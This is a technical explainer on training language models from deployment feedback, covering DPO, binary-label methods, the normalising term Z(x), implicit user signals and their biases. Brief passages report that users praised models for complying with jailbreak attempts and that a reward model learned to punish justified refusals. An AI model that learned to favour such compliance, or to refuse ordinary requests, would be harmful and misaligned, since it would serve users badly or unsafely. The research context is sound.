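# Training language models on deployment feedback: paired preferences and binary signals

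## The quantities and kinds of data that the training objectives use

Preference training follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use judgements of the model's responses to make the responses people judged good more likely and the ones they judged bad less likely. Paid raters supply many of these judgements. Once the model is in use, its users supply others when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, accept or reject suggestions, or write complaints. The success or failure of the tools that the model calls also provides feedback.

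Raters usually see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, while users see one response and occasionally mark it. The two best-known methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its standard form and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), both need comparisons like the raters'. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that most data in user logs consists of one prompt, one response and one piece of feedback. They also expect comparisons to become harder to collect, because people find it difficult to choose between two strong responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *KTO* that good-or-bad marks on single responses are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. However, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes an awkward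 term, Z(x), from the equation that links feedback to the model, and a mark on a single response doesn't.

### The policy, the reference model and the distance between them

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. For the prompt "The sky is", a policy might give "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" a probability of 0.01. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. If a team starts from last month's chat model, the reference is an unchanged copy of that model.

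The log-ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of one response:

```
s(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)
```

If training doubles a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, s is log 2, or about 0.69. If training halves the probability, s is about −0.69. Before the first update, s is zero for every response. Computing s requires only the probabilities that the two models give to an existing response, so neither model has to generate new text.

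The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy as a whole is from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19.

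A reward r(x,y) is a number that measures how good response y is as an answer to x. It can come from a check, such as a test suite that gives a program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It can also come from a reward model, a separate model that predicts the feedback a response would get. Given a tax question and a draft answer, for example, a reward model might return 1.7. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which developers add a layer with a single numerical output to a fine-tuned language model and fit the model to pairs of responses, so that the chosen response scores above the rejected one.

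The data also differ in which model wrote the responses. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model version that the current update will change, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version, as when a team trains today's model on last month's rated answers. A team can keep its data on-policy by generating new answers before each update. Feedback logs are nearly always off-policy by the time anyone trains on them, and Richemond and colleagues also treat the model that produced the log as unknown.

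### The goal and its solution

Nearly all the methods start from the same goal:

```
maximise over π:   average r(x,y) for y drawn from π   −   β × KL(π, π_ref)
```

The positive number β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to human preferences and to machine-checked correctness, changing only the source of r. It also notes that common reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), optimise approximations of this objective.

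The goal has an exact solution, at least on paper:

```
π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of   π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β )
```

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), which grows with the reward r, and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

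The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the first line and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

```
r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

For one prompt, the goal is the average of r(x,y) − β s(x,y) over the policy's own responses. Put the expression for r into it, and the reference model drops out:

```
average of [ r(x,y) − β s(x,y) ]  =  β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_opt)
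```

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), at π = π_opt. This assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, since no finite reward can raise a probability of exactly zero.

For the best policy, then, with s(x,y) as its log-ratio:

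```
r(x,y) = β s(x,y) + β log Z(x)
```

The term β s(x,y) is the implied reward. Developers can compute it from the policy and the reference model, without a separate reward model. The equation holds only approximately during training, and training with the direct objectives adjusts the policy until its implied rewards fit the feedback.

### Why Z(x) is the difficulty

Z(x) sums a quantity over every possible response, and the policy doesn't appear in it. Once developers have fixed the reward, the reference model and β, Z(x) therefore depends only on the prompt, not on which response a user saw. It roughly measures how well the reference model does on that prompt.

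A small invented case shows the consequence. Let a good response earn reward 1 and a bad one 0, and set β = 1.

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good responses, reference model | 20% | 80% |
| Z(x) | 1.34 | 2.37 |
| β log Z(x) | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Share of good responses, best policy | 40% | 92% |
| Implied reward of a good response | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Implied reward of a bad response | −0.30 | −0.86 |

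A good response earns the same reward on both prompts, but the correct log-ratio is about five times as large on the hard prompt. A developer with a single thumbs-up knows that the two terms on the right of the equation should add up to 1, but not how much each contributes.

Estimating Z(x) directly is possible in principle. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) rewrites it as the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model. With a good-or-bad reward, this requires only the share of good responses, but estimating that share takes several judged responses per prompt, and a user log typically has one. Rewards on a continuous scale can require far more samples. If they follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples, because rare high rewards dominate the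 average. A response three standard deviations above the mean contributes e^30, or about 10^13, times as much as one with the mean reward.

Two responses to the same prompt avoid the problem, because they share the same Z(x) and subtraction removes it:

```
r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β s(x,y₁) − β s(x,y₂)
```

DPO builds its loss on this difference, in which β log Z(x) cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. Subtracting the reward of a bad response to the hard prompt from the reward of a good response to the easy one leaves a remainder of more than half a point from the two values of β log Z(x), and this remainder is unrelated to the quality of either response.

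Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences between responses nor the best policy. That amount cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so a pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good. Matrenok and colleagues point out that when both responses are better than what the model currently produces, a method that trains on the difference can still make one of them less likely.

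Methods for single labels have to handle the β log Z(x) term differently. According to Richemond and colleagues, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, treats Z(x) as constant across the prompts in a training batch. Richemond and colleagues instead train a second function to predict β log Z(x) for each prompt. Leaving the term out is riskier with logged data than with fresh responses. Subtracting a prompt-specific constant from the reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update when the responses are on-policy. Richemond and colleagues show that it generally does change the update when the responses are off-policy, so an error in the constant becomes an error in the update.

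### Where β goes

Papers on single-label training define "reward" differently, which often causes mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reward in the KTO loss as the log-ratio alone and multiply by β later. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduces BCO, includes β in the reward. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 2, the reward is 2 in the KTO paper and 0.2 in the BCO paper.

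The same software can use both conventions. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a manual page for the open-source training library TRL, writes the loss with β outside the log-ratio, but the "rewards" logged during training already include β. Any threshold applied to the reward has to change with the convention. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 on the KTO paper's scale is 0.05 on the BCO paper's.

From here on, s(x,y) is the log-ratio without β, and the implied reward is β s(x,y). Richemond and colleagues write τ instead of β, and their V(x) equals β log Z(x) at the optimum.

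### Four shapes of data

Training programs receive feedback in one of four forms. A pair holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Dataset formats and types*, another page of Hugging Face's TRL manual, gives the example of the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. A binary label marks a single response to a prompt as true or false. For multi-step reasoning, TRL also accepts one label per step. A numerical score replaces true or false with a number, such as a star rating or the share of test cases that a program passes. Text is whatever the user wrote next, such as "this crashes on an empty list". It can describe the fault, which a label can't, but the equations above can't use it directly. Somebody has to convert it into a label or a score, or train on the words themselves.

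Converting one shape into another is often easy and usually loses something.

- **Pair to binary labels.** Developers mark the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this in their experiments and call the assumption naive. If a user picked the less wrong of two wrong answers, a wrong answer now carries a good mark.
- **Score to binary label.** This takes a threshold. In one of their tests Jung and colleagues count a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so a 4 and a 1 become the same label.
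- **Scores to a pair.** Two scored responses to one prompt make a pair, but the size of the gap disappears. A program that passes all its tests beats one that passes 10%, and so does a program that passes 20%, and the two records look alike.
- **Binary label to pair.** Hugging Face's table of conversions offers no route in this direction. The second response doesn't exist, and somebody has to generate it.

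### An invented week of feedback

Consider a week in the life of a chat assistant that can also call tools. The numbers are invented and describe no real product.

| What the log holds | Number | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100,000 | |
| Responses with a thumbs-up | 700 | binary label |
| Responses with a thumbs-down | 300 | binary label |
| Prompts where the user saw two responses and chose one | 500 | pair |
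| Responses with a checkable tool outcome | 20,000 | binary label |
| Tool outcomes that were failures (part of the 20,000) | 4,000 | binary label |
| Responses that drew a written complaint | 3,000 | text |

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks fall on different prompts. The groups may overlap, because a failed tool call can also receive a thumbs-down and a complaint. The feedback therefore covers at most 25,000 responses, and at least 75,000 have none.

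A team that trains with DPO alone can use the 500 pairs. It can't make more pairs by matching the 700 liked responses with the 300 disliked ones, because the prompts differ and Z(x) would not cancel. If the team instead splits the 500 pairs into 1,000 binary labels and adds them to the 1,000 ratings, it has 2,000 binary labels from users, in addition to 20,000 from tools.

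## What the feedback of a deployed model records

In the hypothetical week, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 1,000 of 100,000 responses. A training program treats each thumbs-up as proof that the response was good, but the user may have meant only that the answer was polite, or that the fifth attempt finally worked. The value of a label depends on who gave it, what they were reacting to, and which users gave no rating.

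### The signals one by one

Users give thumbs and star ratings by clicking a control next to a response. The ratings come without reasons, and it can be unclear what they apply to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs from users of Anthropic's model Claude, notes that each thumb applied to a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer. It also found that users rated conversations favourably, at least in the short term, when those conversations could disempower them, for instance by distorting their understanding of the facts.

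Emoji reactions come from messaging apps, where people already use them on each other's messages. They give a binary label at best, and users may send a laughing face in response to either a joke or a mistake. Meta has nevertheless trained a reward model on "Love" reactions.

When a user chooses between two responses shown side by side, the result is a preference pair, which DPO can use without conversion. The operator can collect these pairs only by deciding to show two responses, and like any preference pair, they don't indicate whether either response is good.

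Regenerating a response also leaves two responses to one prompt, but the user never says which one they prefer. Pressing the regenerate button suggests that the first response fell short, though some users just want a second idea. Retyping the same prompt does much the same thing. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that 4.8% repeated an earlier request without adding anything.

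Edits carry more information, because the original and the user's corrected version form a pair for the same prompt. The best measurements come from programming. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of developers working with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. Of the code the agents wrote, users committed 59.4% to their projects and deleted 29.8%. A deletion doesn't show whether the code was wrong or the developer had changed the plan.

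Each suggestion that a user accepts or ignores gives one binary label, and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains directly on these labels. Acceptance depends on how closely users check the output. Users kept 65.0% of what the agents produced when agents wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when humans and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may reflect better output or less scrutiny. The agent-written code also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as the jointly written code, so a high acceptance rate can coexist with less secure code.

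Every session produces a record of whether the user continued or left, but that record is hard to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users in logs, counts an abrupt exit as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction and gives it the same full weight as a thumbs-down. But people also leave abruptly because they have what they came for. According to counts in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), only about a third of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, contain a second user message. It seems unlikely that the answers in the other two-thirds all failed.

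Search engines use clicks to estimate users' satisfaction, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) points out that many chat systems offer almost nothing to click. It studies mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes. It finds that users behave very differently from one another and that response length strongly affects their behaviour, so a long pause may reflect a long response rather than interest.

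The user's next message is text, so someone has to work out whether it contains a complaint, a correction, thanks or a new question.

Tool outcomes, such as a test passing or a database rejecting a query, come from the software environment instead of the user. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' data sent 229,000 prompts, and their agents made 2 million tool calls, about nine per prompt, so tool outcomes can outnumber every other signal. Tool outcomes don't show whether the action was the one the user wanted, since code can pass its tests and still solve the wrong problem. A failure also isn't always the model's fault. *TRACE* counts timeouts as tool failures, but an overloaded server may cause a timeout.

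| Signal | Who produces it | Data shape | Measured frequency | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, stars | User | Binary label or score | – | The reason, and which part of the conversation it covers |
| Emoji reaction | User | Binary label | – | What the emoji means in context |
| Side-by-side choice | User, when the operator shows two responses | Pair | Set by the operator | Whether either response is good |
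| Regeneration | User | Two responses, no stated choice | Repeated prompts: 4.8% of user messages in WildChat | Whether the second response is better |
| Edit or deletion | User | Pair, or binary label for a deletion | 29.8% of agent code deleted in SWE-chat | Whether the response was wrong or the plan changed |
| Accepted or ignored suggestion | User | Binary label | Every suggestion shown | How carefully the user checked |
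| Continuing or leaving | User | Binary label, by inference | Every session | Whether the user left satisfied |
| Next message | User | Text | Feedback in 18% to 38% of follow-up messages in WildChat, by automatic counts | Whether it is a complaint or a new request |
| Tool outcome | Software | Binary label or score | About nine tool calls per prompt in SWE-chat | Whether the user wanted this action |

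A dash means that none of the studies discussed here measured the frequency.

### Silence is not a negative label

Most responses in a log have no label, and a developer who used them as bad examples would mislabel many good ones. Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 responses in the invented week satisfied their users, and 700 of those users clicked thumbs-up. If the developer marked the other 99,300 responses as bad, 59,300 of them would be satisfactory, and the policy would learn to avoid many of the answers it should give.

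Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples. The 700 responses are known positives and the others are an unsorted mixture. If nobody gives a thumbs-up to a bad response, the chance of a thumbs-up is a product:

```
P(thumbs-up | x,y)  =  P(good | x,y)  ×  P(thumbs-up | good, x,y)
```

A classifier trained to tell marked responses from unmarked ones estimates the left-hand side. If satisfied users click at the same rate whatever the prompt and response, the last factor is a constant, c, and dividing by c gives the probability that the response is good. Here c is 700/60,000, or about 1.2%, so a response with a 0.9% chance of a thumbs-up has a 77% chance of being good. The developer can rank responses correctly without knowing c, because dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't change their order.

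The method fails when satisfied users click at different rates on different kinds of response. If they click on 3% of jokes and 0.5% of tax answers, a good joke appears six times as good as an equally good tax answer, and training on that estimate would teach the model to joke more often.

Users who give no feedback don't necessarily approve of the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at a sample of 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset in which earlier annotators had found 48 errors. Users had given feedback only 11 times, so most of the errors received none.

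The safest default is to treat an unmarked response as missing data. Even then, the missing data can change the overall result. In SWE-chat, a language model scored each recorded session for success, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if users had abandoned 30% of all sessions before the tool captured them, and these sessions scored zero, the average would fall to 51.2.

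### Who gives feedback, and on which prompts

Users who click are not a random sample. The invented example below compares two versions of a model. Version B satisfies more users than version A, but its failures are more annoying, so a larger share of its dissatisfied users click.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Satisfied users who click | 1% | 1% |
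| Dissatisfied users who click | 5% | 8% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 85 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 120 |
| Approval rate | 44% | 41% |

Both approval rates are about half the true satisfaction rate, and they rank the versions in the wrong order. The distortion follows a simple rule:

```
thumbs-up        satisfied users        click rate of satisfied users
-----------  =  --------------------  ×  --------------------------------
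thumbs-down      dissatisfied users      click rate of dissatisfied users
```

For the invented week of 700 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, the rule gives a satisfaction rate of 92% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely to click, but only 54% if satisfied users were twice as likely to click. The log is compatible with both, so to find the click rates, the operator has to ask a random sample of users, including those who didn't click, whether they were satisfied.

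Users in real conversations write far more complaints than praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 92 negative reactions and 9 positive ones in their hand-labelled sample. They explain that users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it. Their explanation is plausible, but the imbalance alone doesn't prove that dissatisfied users respond more often, since it would also appear if most users were dissatisfied.

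In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that prompts that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Reading examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety training, and the users' praise encouraged the model to continue. Training on praise without checking the prompts would reward compliance with these requests.

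The two datasets also differ in ways that limit how far their findings generalize. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and mostly brought everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS-Chat-1M as coming from Chatbot Arena, a site where people go to test models. Praised prompts had the highest average quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS, so praise is not a reliable sign of a good prompt across both sites. Baumann and colleagues' developers are also a selected group, since they had to install a logging tool and work in public.

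### Counting feedback in conversations

Three counts of the WildChat corpus give very different results. The percentages below are shares of the messages users sent after their first one.

| Count | Method | Any feedback | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward | gpt-oss-120b, 10,000 messages | 18% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 38% | 1.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | By hand, 34 conversations | 92% | – |

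The first row comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which built a reward model from WildChat and counted a message as feedback only if it explicitly expressed a view of the previous response. Jin and colleagues also counted messages in which users refined their request or added details. Someone who asks for a poem and then writes "make it about autumn" may be unhappy with the poem or may only now have thought of autumn. Only Jin and colleagues' definition counts this message as feedback. The hand count is the most inclusive, but it covers only 34 conversations, and a few long ones supply much of the total. Praise is rare in all of these sources.

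Feedback also concentrates in long conversations. Jin and colleagues found that in 83% of messages after the fifth turn, users were trying the same request again and giving feedback. Users who are satisfied early have no reason to continue, so a dataset of long conversations over-represents difficult tasks and persistent people.

One member of Don-Yehiya's team hand-labelled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least two user messages. Of the 223 left after non-English and offensive conversations were removed, 77 contained feedback. The paper gives this share as about 30%. The share across the whole dataset is much lower, since only a third of all conversations have a second user message.

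### How reliably a classifier finds it

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to find the feedback in them. Their prompt described five kinds: rephrasing a request, correcting an error, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. The model never confused praise with complaints, but it missed some feedback and flagged some passages incorrectly. Of the 134 passages it flagged, 58 matched the 101 that the human annotator had marked, which gives a precision of 43% (the share of flagged passages that were correct) and a recall of 58% (the share of real cases that the model found).

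When the researchers left out the five descriptions and simply asked the model to find signs of satisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of cases.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on conversations in which they had labelled every user message. GPT-4o-mini with the original prompt had a precision of 76% and a recall of 27%. With a new prompt that included examples, precision fell to 61% and recall rose to 36%, so the classifier still missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. The task is difficult partly because people don't fully agree on what counts as feedback. Agreement between annotators in the two studies was 0.65 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

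All these figures compare a model's interpretation of a message with another reader's. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) instead used labels from users, who had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether a classifier could detect that dissatisfaction from the user's next message. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision as the classifier flags more messages. Random guessing scores 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying response. The best classifier reached 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26.1%.

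These are poor results for a signal that developers hope to train on. A small classifier that was given only the model's response, not the user's reply, scored 32.0%, close to the best score. The dataset has just 107 conversations and scores varied a lot between random splits, so small differences mean little. Still, many dissatisfied users seem to write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction. One user who wanted a shorter text wrote only "SHORTER". Methods designed to detect unusual messages found such short replies more easily when they could compare them with the user's previous message.

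A developer can trade some recall for precision by acting only on strong signals. *TRACE* multiplies the weight of each signal by the classifier's confidence in it, takes the highest result, and passes the session on for analysis if that result is at least 0.7. Explicit signals such as a thumbs-down pass automatically. A weak hint with a weight of 0.5 can't reach the threshold, however confident the classifier is, and a stronger hint with a weight of 0.8 needs a confidence of at least 0.875. Several weak hints together don't pass either, because the rule takes the highest result instead of the sum.

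### WildReward: recovering approval and correcting unfair complaints

Peng and colleagues found that explicit praise in WildChat was too rare to supply good examples, and that some complaints were unjustified because the model had rightly refused a sensitive request.

First, gpt-oss-120b sorted each user's reply into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. It labeled a reply neutral whenever there was no strong evidence for another level. Positive engagement covers relevant follow-up questions, on the assumption that people who ask for more found the answer useful.

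Next they searched the neutral messages for unstated approval. They counted a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a message with positive feedback no more than two turns away. They reasoned that someone who stays on one topic and expresses satisfaction nearby was probably satisfied at the neutral message too. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%. The direct evidence for the rule is thin, since the researchers checked only 20 cases, of which 90% supported it.

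They then had gpt-oss-120b re-examine the rejections and corrections, and fixed 572 labels where a user had objected to a justified refusal. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral replies instead of counting them as negative, which left 186,000 labelled responses.

The reward model learns from these labels without any pairs. With the four remaining levels numbered from 1 to 4, it estimates three probabilities and adds them up:

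```
reward  =  1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)
```

A response with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 gets a reward of 2.75. This method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction. The labels still come from different prompts, so the model also has to distinguish the effect of a good response from the effect of an easy prompt. The classifier losses have the same problem.

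Peng and colleagues tested their reward model on benchmarks that check whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They compared the 8-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial features such as style and length can mislead a reward model, it scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the next best model. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users penalize long but wrong answers, which would explain the strong result on RM-Bench. Because gpt-oss-120b interpreted every reply, its own judgement may also have contributed.

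The performance of reward models depended on the number of users as well as the number of labels. When datasets were the same size, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users performed better.

The 572 corrected refusals make up only 0.3% of the data, but they changed the model's behaviour substantially. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter version preferred the right response on the safety parts of RM-Bench.

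| | Sensitive prompts, where refusing is right | Ordinary prompts, where helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusals | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model learned from angry users to give refusals low scores. The corrections made it much better at recognising justified refusals but 25 points worse at preferring helpful answers on ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues emphasise the gain, but a policy trained on the corrected model might refuse too often, so a developer who uses this method should check both results.

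### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

Converting ratings into pairs, or pairs into ratings, makes sense only if people judge the same way in both formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports a test of this with 500 pairs of responses. One group of 13 workers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the two responses directly. Both formats allowed ties. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison.

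| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The rating and comparison formats agreed on about 41% of the pairs, and the paper's headline figure is 60% disagreement. Most of that disagreement involves a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Some of the disagreement is variation between individuals, because the raters and the comparers were different people. Even workers who used the same comparison format agreed only 62.7% of the time, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

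In the same study, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons, and the two matched on only 42% of pairs, even though differences between people could not have caused the mismatch. The format itself seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues report that people sometimes gave more weight to accuracy in one format and to the density of information in the other.

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) comes closer to testing the same people twice. In this study, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words with memory aids written by a language model. They rated single aids on a five-point scale and also chose between two aids for the same word. Leaving out ties, the ratings and choices favoured the same aid for 67.5% of 80 pairs, close to the two in three from Bansal and colleagues. The researchers pooled the labels across students, so the figure doesn't show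 whether each student was consistent.

The app also recorded how many attempts the students needed to learn each word. The memory aid that led to faster learning had the higher ratings in 50.7% of 73 pairs, and students chose it directly in 40.7% of 59 pairs. With samples this small, neither figure is clearly different from guessing. A student's own rating of an aid had almost no correlation with how quickly that student learned the word. The feedback recorded which aids students liked, so a developer who wanted them to learn faster would have had to measure the learning.

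## Direct Preference Optimization: learning from two responses to one prompt

A user who picks one of two responses gives no score to either. To train on that choice, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

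σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))
```

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. Under this model, people occasionally choose the worse response, but less often as the gap in reward widens.

### From a choice to a loss

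Standard RLHF fits a reward model to these probabilities and then trains the policy with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues do both in one step. They substitute β s(x,y) + β log Z(x) for each reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Because both responses answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels. This leaves the margin, the implied reward of the chosen response, y_w, minus that of the rejected one, y_l. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice:

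```
DPO loss = −log σ( β s(x,y_w) − β s(x,y_l) )
```

The rater's generosity also cancels out if it raises both rewards by the same amount. A rater who would give almost everything five stars and a rater who never goes above three can make the same choice between two responses. With separate ratings, a developer can't easily tell whether a high rating comes from a generous rater or a good response.

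The simpler procedure performed well in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO. When human judges compared summaries from the two models, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

### One update in numbers

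Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected response's to −3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The table compares this pair with the same pair before training and with a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

| | Before training | Worked example | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen response | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Log-ratio of rejected response | 0 | −3 | +2 |
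| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted probability of the user's choice | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The gradient weight in the last row controls the size of the update:

```
update  ∝  β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]
```

Each ∇ term is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. The update adds the term for the chosen response and subtracts the term for the rejected one, with the same weight on both. That weight is 0.38 in the worked example. It shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

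Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On the summarisation task it produced nonsense, including a summary that repeated the word "when" over and over.

The example also shows that, with a small β, the predicted preference responds weakly to changes in the policy. The chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely. Their relative odds have changed by a factor of 148, but the predicted preference is only 62%. A prediction of 99% would require a gap of about 46 between the log-ratios. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a gradient weight of only 0.08. A larger β therefore makes the updates shrink before the policy has moved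 as far from the reference model.

### Why the two responses must share a prompt

If a team paired a liked response to one prompt with a disliked response to another, the two values of β log Z(x) would not cancel, and the DPO loss has no term for the difference. The earlier example of a hard and an easy prompt shows the effect of omitting this difference. In that example, a good response has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The table gives the predictions of the best possible policy.

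| Liked response | Disliked response | True difference in reward | Margin in the DPO loss | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, hard prompt | Bad, hard prompt | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Good, hard prompt | Bad, easy prompt | 1 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Good, easy prompt | Bad, hard prompt | 1 | 0.4 | 61% |

The true difference is the same in all three rows, but the predictions vary because the prompts differ. Training on such pairs would change a policy that was already right. The two thumbs ratings also come from different users, so differences in how generously they rate no longer cancel out, and neither user compared the two responses.

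*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as a yes-or-no prediction problem whose input is one prompt and two responses. In the invented log, only the 500 side-by-side choices have this form. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) presents the need for both responses to share a prompt as a limitation that single-label methods were designed to overcome.

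Since a pair doesn't show whether either response is good, DPO can also train a model towards a harmful answer. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and one response gives twice the safe dose while the other gives ten times. If the user picks the first, DPO trains the model towards it, just as it would towards the better written of two correct answers.

### The chosen response can become less likely

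The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474 as the worked example, but the chosen response is about 55 times less likely than before training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss.

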